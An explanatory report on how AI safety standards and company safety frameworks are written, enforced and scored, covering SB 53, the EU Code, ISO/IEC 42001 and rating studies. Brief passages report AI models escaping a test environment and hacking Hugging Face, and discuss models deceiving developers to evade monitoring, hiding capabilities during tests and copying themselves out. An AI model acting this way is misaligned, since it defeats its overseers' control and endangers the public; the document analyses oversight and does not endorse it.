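# Evaluating the Quality of AI Safety Standards and Frameworks

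## What are AI safety standards and frameworks, and what does quality mean for them?

AI safety standards and frameworks are documents that set out how an organisation should find, measure and limit the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Companies, standards bodies and governments all write them. Some cover any harm an AI system might do, including a hiring tool treating applicants unfairly. Others cover only catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An organisation can ignore some of these documents without penalty, but a state can sue it for violating others.

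AI safety standards and frameworks come in four main kinds. One is the formal standard, a document agreed through a recognised standards body. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation runs its processes, so a company can meet all of its requirements and still sell an unsafe product. The requirements cover who is responsible for AI risks, how staff assess them and how managers review the results.

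The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage). It suggests outcomes for each but does not specify how fully an organisation must achieve them.

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These frameworks usually work by setting thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a specific response. For instance, if tests show that a model could give someone real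 help in making a weapon, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before proceeding.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code tied to law. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission to accompany the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots). The Act binds these companies whether or not they sign the Code. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but Stelling and colleagues explain that it must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set risk-management criteria.

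| Kind and example | Who writes it | Who follows it | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal standard: ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies, working through ISO and IEC | Any organisation that chooses to | The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| Government framework: NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US government agency | Any organisation that chooses to | Nothing, unless a contract or another law makes it binding |
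| Company safety framework: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer | The same developer | Bad publicity and, in California, a possible fine |
| Code tied to law: EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Developers that sign | The developer loses a ready way to show compliance and may face fines under the AI Act |

One developer can fall under several of these at once. In an August 2025 letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign the EU Code and argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

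### The legal weight of a company's own words

For years, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California changed this with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's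 Attorney General can sue for it.

The act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment and risks from the developer's internal use of its models, but it mostly leaves the content under each topic to the developer. California therefore enforces whatever the company chose to write, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, has described the act's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The act does offer some protection against developers quietly weakening their frameworks, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

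How much the law can enforce then depends on the framework's wording. Most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues read use discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for significant actions like pausing development. It is hard to see how a developer could violate a promise to consider something. They also note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces as it implements the act.

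The EU's Code sets criteria for frameworks, so the AI Office can examine whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start of that power. In the United States, New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

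Enforcement in California has barely begun. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework, and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, over a different matter. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance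 statutes. The state wants injunctions and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and no court had ruled when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to the idea behind SB 53, although those policies may not be the same as OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

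SB 53 did not cover the July events, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and the act's definitions suggest why. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so there is some room to argue that the events qualified. OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

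The text may soon change. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California establish its own safety standards, license independent auditors and cut the reporting window to 48 hours. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* argues for the plan but concedes that none of it is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December.

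### From text to lower risk

A safety document can lower risk only through a series of steps. Someone writes it, and a developer adopts it, which here means formally accepting it by signing, publishing or certifying. The developer then complies by doing what the document requires. Compliance changes a decision the developer would otherwise have made, and the new decision makes harm less likely or less severe. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so adoption, for example, is only weak evidence of lower risk.

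For example, a standard or framework might require a developer to test, before releasing a model, whether it can carry out serious cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if it can.

The word "release" can leave a gap in the text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. A rule that applies only at release would not yet have required a test of that model. SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring a framework to address risks from internal use, but the developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until it deploys the model. The word "serious" is also a weakness because, without a threshold, the developer can decide what counts as serious after seeing the results.

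A better standard or framework has no effect at a company that has not adopted it. SB 53, for example, does not require a developer with $400 million in revenue to publish a framework, however capable its model. Adoption can also be partial. An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification defines the scope of the management system that the auditor examines, and it may leave out the team that trains the models.

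The February dispute was about compliance. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework when it released the model. The Midas Project argued that this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), which it believed the model lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who found nothing ambiguous in the documents. OpenAI had tested the model and published the result, but informed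 people still disagreed about whether it had complied, largely because of the framework's wording, which nobody had tested against a real release.

Even when a company complies with a standard, the standard may not change any of its decisions. A team can run the required test a week before launch, when the date is fixed and the safeguards are built, and file the result. The company would have released the same model on the same day without the test. An outsider sees a tested model with safeguards whether or not the test affected any decision. To find out, the outsider would need records of what the company planned before the result came in, or an example of a result that delayed a launch.

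A changed decision may not lower the risk. The test behind it may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI acknowledges it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests while it develops better ones. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a model might hide a dangerous capability during testing. Safeguards can also break under attack. Testing can itself cause harm. The Attorney General blames the July attack on OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment with poor oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. If he is right, a rule that required more such tests without improving the environment would have increased the danger.

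*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates three questions about a framework's quality: whether it would keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it, whether the developer will follow it, and whether outsiders can assess the first two. A framework can do well on one question and badly on another. A pledge to halt all work at the first sign of danger might greatly reduce risk if a company kept it, but few companies would. Any company can keep a pledge to run tests "where appropriate", but such a pledge has little effect. A company might also have an excellent policy and follow it fully, but publish too little for its customers and regulators to have reason to believe this.

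### Indicators, reliability and validity

Nobody can see how much risk a safety document removes just by looking at it, so people rely on indicators, which are observable things that stand in for a quality they cannot observe directly. For example, diners cannot see how likely a restaurant's kitchen is to make them ill, so they read the hygiene rating on the door.

Whether the rating deserves their trust depends on several properties. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, give the same score. If one inspector gives a kitchen five stars on Tuesday and a colleague gives it two on Wednesday, the rating has low reliability. Convergent validity is the degree to which independent measures of the same quality agree. The rating would show it if a laboratory counted bacteria on the worktops, without knowing the ratings, and found more in the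 low-rated kitchens. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later outcomes. The rating would show this if low-rated restaurants later gave more of their customers food poisoning.

A rating can have the first property and lack the others. If every inspector judged kitchens by how shiny the floor was, they would agree almost perfectly but learn very little about the risk of food poisoning. A second inspectorate with the same checklist would not help much, because its ratings would match the first set whether or not the checklist measured food safety. Predictive validity matters most to diners, but it is also the hardest property to establish, because it requires data on many restaurants and enough cases of illness to compare them.

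Candidate indicators of quality for AI safety documents include scores that experts give to the text and plainer facts, such as how many organisations have adopted a document, how hard it is to implement, how often it is revised, and how auditable it is. Auditability is the degree to which an independent party with suitable access could establish whether a developer met a requirement. Each of these facts has more than one possible explanation. For example, a hundred companies may sign a document because it helps them manage risk or because it requires almost nothing of them.

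## What should a good safety framework contain?

Experts who score a safety framework first have to decide what a good one would contain. Alaga and colleagues ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable, whether the developer will follow it, and whether outsiders can assess both. They split these three questions into seven criteria and give graders 21 indicators to help judge the criteria.

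| Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Whether the framework allows for mistakes and surprises | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
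| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep its commitments | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff who carry out the framework have the means to do so | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

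To do well on credibility, a developer has to explain, with evidence, how its tests and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Alaga and colleagues treat agreement among experts as weaker support than experiments or case studies, partly because experts may be biased. They also don't use industry best practice as the benchmark. If the only acceptable policy turned out to be training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, a framework that followed every current best practice would still deserve a bad grade.

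Robustness matters because some of the developer's assumptions will probably be wrong. A developer can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the relevant threshold, or run several different tests for the same risk in case one misses it. These measures take time and money, so graders should also consider whether the reduction in risk justifies them.

Feasibility, compliance and empowerment depend more on the company than on the document. A commitment is feasible if the necessary science exists and the company has the staff and money to use it. Compliance is more likely if particular people are responsible for each commitment, other people check on them, and employees are penalized for ignoring the rules. To be empowered, staff need enough time and information, and protection from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team.

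To earn a top grade on transparency, a framework's text should be complete enough for another organisation to implement it. External scrutiny covers both independent experts who review the framework and auditors who check that the company follows it.

Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues suggest that experts could grade through a survey, a Delphi study (in which they grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again) or an audit with access to confidential information. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, so four of the seven criteria are hard to grade well from the published text alone.

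Alaga and colleagues admit six limitations:

- The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a bad grade learns what to improve but not how.
- Qualities such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree.
- Graders need expertise in AI safety, and few people have it.
- The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
- Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale.
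- The criteria have no weights, although some surely matter more than others.

The lack of weights could mislead people badly. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would have a respectable average but would not keep anyone safe. This is partly why Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. If someone insists on one, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. A framework that scored 0.1 out of 1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for the other two would average 0.63, but the product would be 0.08.

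### A list of contents

A company that wants to know what to write will find more help in the nine criteria that Titus (2024), in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, proposed a few months before the rubric. A framework should:

1. cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet;
2. state how much risk the developer will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity;
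3. define its thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
4. describe the tests in detail;
5. commit the developer to particular safeguards at each threshold;
6. choose safeguards that would actually work;
7. set up governance that makes the company keep its commitments;
8. include a process for regular updates;
9. commit the developer to publishing most test methods and results.

Much of this overlaps with the rubric. The main difference is that Titus treats the acceptable level of risk as a separate requirement, while the rubric includes it under credibility. Titus also says much less than the rubric does about whether safety staff have the money, time and independence to do their jobs.

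Titus applied the nine criteria to the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2023, and concluded that they were better than nothing but too vague and not cautious enough. Neither company had publicly declared how much risk it would accept. One of OpenAI's commitments also had a flaw that a simple checklist could miss. OpenAI put a model in its "critical" category for autonomy if, among other things, the model could copy itself out of the company's systems despite the security in place. The company promised to add enough safeguards to reduce such a model's risk to "high". Titus pointed out that a model that met this definition could already escape, which would make the other safeguards useless. A more robust framework would not allow the company to train or keep a model that came close to this threshold.

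### Risk tolerance and if-then pairs

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further on acceptable risk. Its model comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and Stelling and colleagues later based their own assessment of company frameworks on it. The model has four parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. The analysis is the most distinctive part, and it starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed.

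Other industries already set risk tolerances. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues would eventually like AI risk tolerances to combine probability with a measured severity, such as dollars of damage per year. Until that is practical, they would accept a probability for a described scenario. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

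A risk tolerance is too abstract to guide engineers' daily work, so the developer has to translate it into things that staff can measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how often testers get round them. The developer sets a threshold for each and requires that if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, development has to stop until they can.

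Suppose a developer decides to accept at most a 1% chance per year that someone uses its model to black out a large city. Experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model able to solve 50% of a set of hard hacking tasks would create a 5% chance per year. The developer plans to use a filter that blocks malicious requests. If risk falls in proportion to the share of malicious requests it blocks, the filter has to block at least 80% of them, because 5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%. The pair would then be "if the model solves 50% of the hacking tasks, the filter must block at least 80% of malicious requests in testing."

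The developer needed the 1% tolerance to work out the 80%. The table gives the block rate the filter would need for several tolerances, and for a more capable model that would create a 20% annual risk without safeguards.

| Annual risk the developer accepts | Block rate needed when the risk without safeguards is 5% | Block rate needed when it is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 95% |
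| 0.1% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Not stated | Undefined | Undefined |

Suppose the developer never states a tolerance and its filter blocks 60% of requests. The annual risk is then 2%, but nobody can say whether that is too high. If the developer improves the filter to 80% and keeps it there while it moves to the more capable model, the risk rises from 1% to 4% and the developer has broken no rule. Campos and colleagues are especially worried that risk will keep rising like this when nobody has set a limit. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, though most outsiders can't tell what it is, because its choice of safeguards implies that it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

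These calculations depend on the experts' estimates, which could be wrong. If the first model's risk without safeguards were actually 20%, a filter that blocks 80% of requests would leave a risk of 4%. An attacker might also rephrase a blocked request until one version gets through, in which case the filter would remove much less than 80% of the risk. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand in detail how AI could cause harm in the real world, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

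The comparison with aviation is also weak because an AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, might behave better when it is being inspected. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) examines five company documents and concludes that they fall below the baseline for risk assessment in mature fields. MIRI, a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, adds that in those fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. Even a developer that copied aviation's methods perfectly would therefore have less reason than an aircraft maker to trust its risk estimates.

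### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, requires an organisation to set its own criteria for which AI risks it will accept, assess its systems against them and keep records. An auditor checks that the organisation does so, but does not have to test the model. Because the standard sets no maximum level of risk, a company that accepts a 0.1% annual chance of enabling a serious attack could earn the same certificate as one that accepts 10%.

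There is still a good argument for judging processes. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which works on the security of AI systems, argues that benchmarks cannot measure security, and that a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure. It points out that over 30 years, software security moved from attacking finished programs towards setting standards for how companies build them. A model can pass every test its developer thought of, but a good process might lead someone to think of a test that was missing. However, a certificate shows little about how well the process finds problems, so a customer would also want to see which problems it has found.

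The NIST AI Risk Management Framework includes a stopping rule, which advises organisations to stop development and deployment when a system poses unacceptable risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) strongly endorses this principle, but *CORTEX* (2025) criticises the framework for offering no formal method of quantifying risk, which makes it hard to know when the rule applies. NIST intended the framework for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes, and a single numerical threshold seems unlikely to suit both a hospital's scheduling tool and a frontier model.

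### An attempt to measure the gaps

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure the weaknesses of three such documents: the NIST framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist. Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security. For example, the NIST framework uses the term "acceptable limits" without defining it.

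The researchers sorted the concerns by cause, such as ambiguous wording or missing instructions, and rated each one's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then checked a subset, mostly concerns with high ratings. The final list had 136 concerns. The researchers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

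The headline result is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, with even higher figures for ALTAI and the ICO toolkit. But the formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, without considering whether the document addresses them. A document with only one concern, rated high, would score 100%, and its drafters could lower this score by adding minor flaws.

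The percentages also fail to match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The recalculated shares are within three percentage points of each other, so the apparent gap between the documents almost disappears. The paper has other inconsistencies. One table swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, and the discussion section gives NIST's share as 56.41%. The abstract of Madhavan and colleagues' July 2025 revision repeats the original headline figures.

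The average "root cause vulnerability score" that Madhavan and colleagues report for each document depends only on how many causes its concerns had. Each cause's score is its share of the document's total risk, so the scores add up to 1 and their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI's concerns had three causes and the other two documents' had four, which gives the reported averages of 0.33 and 0.25. Madhavan and colleagues interpret ALTAI's higher average as a sign that its weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas, but the average would be the same however the risk was divided among the three causes.

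The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure exposure to attack, and ALTAI has the worst score at 0.51, compared with 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares gives the same three numbers. The index therefore measures how unevenly the concerns are spread across the causes, which indicates very little about how easily someone could attack a system.

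The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. The high agreement suggests that trained readers can find the same vague passages, but it doesn't show that vague passages lead to security breaches. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) describes the NIST framework as "intentionally non-prescriptive", and Madhavan and colleagues accept that the ICO and EU documents were written for purposes other than security. They are right, though, that a company relying on these documents for security would be missing a lot.

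### Specific or flexible commitments

Madhavan and colleagues want more prescriptive rules, and Titus wants developers to quantify their thresholds as far as they can. The main argument for this is that outsiders can check a specific commitment. One threshold in Anthropic's 2023 framework was that access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached it, and because safeguards are expensive, the developer has an incentive to decide that it hasn't. It is much harder to dispute whether a model has scored 50% on a named set of tasks.

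Most developers have nonetheless avoided numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, and notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks to assess their models.

Precise thresholds call for caution, partly because they can be wrong. Suppose a developer tests for biological risk by asking a model what it knows about dangerous pathogens, assuming that the model can only help with what it learned in training. Campos and colleagues point out that a model that can take in very long documents may pick up dangerous knowledge during use. Such a model could score below the threshold and still help someone make a weapon. Precise thresholds can also go out of date. Titus wants more numbers, but worries that developers will tick boxes that quickly become obsolete instead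 of using their judgment.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, clearer wording would have settled whether the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and a numerical threshold would have made it much easier to decide whether the model had such autonomy. But since OpenAI had only proxy tests, the threshold might have been a poor guide to the danger.

A flexible commitment lets a developer respond to unforeseen problems, but it also lets the developer do nothing. Separating risk tolerances from risk indicators allows a compromise. A developer could fix its tolerance at, say, 1% per year and change its tests and safeguards as it learns more, publishing an explanation each time. Outsiders could then ask whether the new test still keeps risk below 1%, which is a better question than whether the new wording sounds as strict. This seems preferable to freezing every detail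 or leaving everything to the developer's judgment, but it only works if someone can estimate the risk reasonably well.

Some developers also want flexibility because their competitors may be less careful. Anthropic's 2023 framework said the company might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The reasoning has some force. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one carries on, the world may end up no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over what happens next. Titus objected that the clause could undermine Anthropic's other commitments if the company could at any time point to a rival it considered reckless.

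The objection is even stronger against a standard that always depends on competitors, not just in emergencies. Imagine two developers whose models would each create a 20% annual risk without safeguards. Both use filters that block 95% of malicious requests, and each promises to keep its filter at least as good as the other's. They then agree that the filters annoy customers, and both cut the block rate to 80% on the same day. Each has kept its promise, but the risk from each model has risen from 1% to 4%. Stelling and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can gradually weaken safety practices, and see strong internal governance as a partial defence.

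Both developers would have breached a fixed tolerance of 1% as soon as they made the cut. But a developer that set such a limit alone could lose customers to a rival that had not. A regulator could avoid this by setting the same tolerance for every developer, as in aviation. Campos and colleagues also think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance, though their reason is that the public bears the risk and the decision should have democratic legitimacy.

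## How are frameworks scored, and do the assessors agree?

SaferAI has scored developers' frameworks in the most detail, in a study published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. In it, Stelling and colleagues turned the risk-management model of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria and scored the frameworks of twelve developers on each one, producing 780 scores.

### SaferAI's 780 scores

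The criteria fall under four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion has a checklist. The one for risk tolerance requires a framework to set a tolerance in each risk domain. This could be an amount of harm, such as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons, or a described scenario. The scorer then picks one of seven marks.

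| Mark | How the framework treats the criterion |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with few details |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it excellently and comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps between scores are smaller near the ends of the scale than in the middle, because SaferAI thinks distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision. On the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer, Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail. G42 (a technology company based in Abu Dhabi), Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median company got 0%. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded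 as "we will". Some criteria can be met in more than one way. For instance, a framework without robust internal evaluations can still get full marks if it calls for third parties to carry them out.

One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three dimensions, and a second gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the group revised them until few disagreements remained. For every score, Stelling and colleagues publish the passages they relied on, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement, in total more than 100,000 words on a little over 100 pages of frameworks. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can look up why SaferAI gave it, which is rare among ratings.

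The table shows the results. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out governance and averages the other three dimensions.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
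| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

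The twelve developers' overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure how close each developer comes to a benchmark that SaferAI deliberately set high, based on aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it has dealt with a third of the risk from its models. A developer that copied the best of the twelve's provisions on each criterion would still score only 54%.

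Companies score much higher on an easier benchmark. Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier AI companies. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, gave six companies 0, 1 or 2 points for each practice, and Anthropic came first with 82%. Anthropic's score two years later was less than half that, but on a harder benchmark, so the drop doesn't mean the company became less than half as safe.

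Criteria that every company passes or every company fails also shift the overall scores without helping to rank the companies. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. In SaferAI's ratings, none of the twelve developers scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. A criterion that everyone fails is still worth having, because it points to something the whole industry neglects.

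The most important limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A developer could score well by defining its capability thresholds clearly, but set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It could also promise a third-party audit and then pick an auditor with little expertise or independence. Nor does the scoring check whether developers keep their commitments. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports them. A careful company could therefore score below a careless one that wrote a more thorough framework.

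SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, and G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This could happen without deliberate favouritism, because an adviser will recommend the practices it believes in and later score them highly. In that case, G42's position partly reflects how well its document matches SaferAI's views rather than how well it would control risk. Assessors with no connection to SaferAI could score G42's framework again to see how much of its lead remains.

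### Seven reviewers and a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from current harms to whistleblowing. Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains that matched their expertise. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic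 came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

Expert discretion has an advantage over a formula when one flaw undermines other parts of a framework. For example, the Future of Life Institute found that nothing in xAI's procedures connects crossing a threshold to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds close to useless. A reviewer can mark down the whole framework for this, whereas a weighted checklist subtracts a few points for the missing link but still gives credit for the thresholds.

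The disadvantage is that outsiders can't see how a grade came about, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages. Seven reviewers can produce a C by all choosing C, or by giving three As, one C and three Fs. A reader should trust the first C much more than the second, but they look the same in the index.

Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 overall, just enough for a C+. The following July it scored 2.28 and got a C, with an arrow marking the decline. If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI's score would rest on thirty grades, and lowering three of them from C+ to C would account for the entire drop. The panel had also gained a member and the index two indicators, so the grade could have changed without any change at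 OpenAI.

It is also not always clear what the grades measure. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese companies, each got a D− for their safety frameworks in July, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. The ratings may therefore be a fair judgment of how much oversight these companies face, but they don't measure the quality of a document. DeepSeek got an F, although it also has no framework and operates under the same regulators.

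Other indicators depend on values as well as evidence. Companies score higher on one for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and on another for completing the institute's own survey. A company could oppose the ban and still manage its risks well, so the domain grades are a better guide to risk management than the overall grade.

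### How much the weights matter

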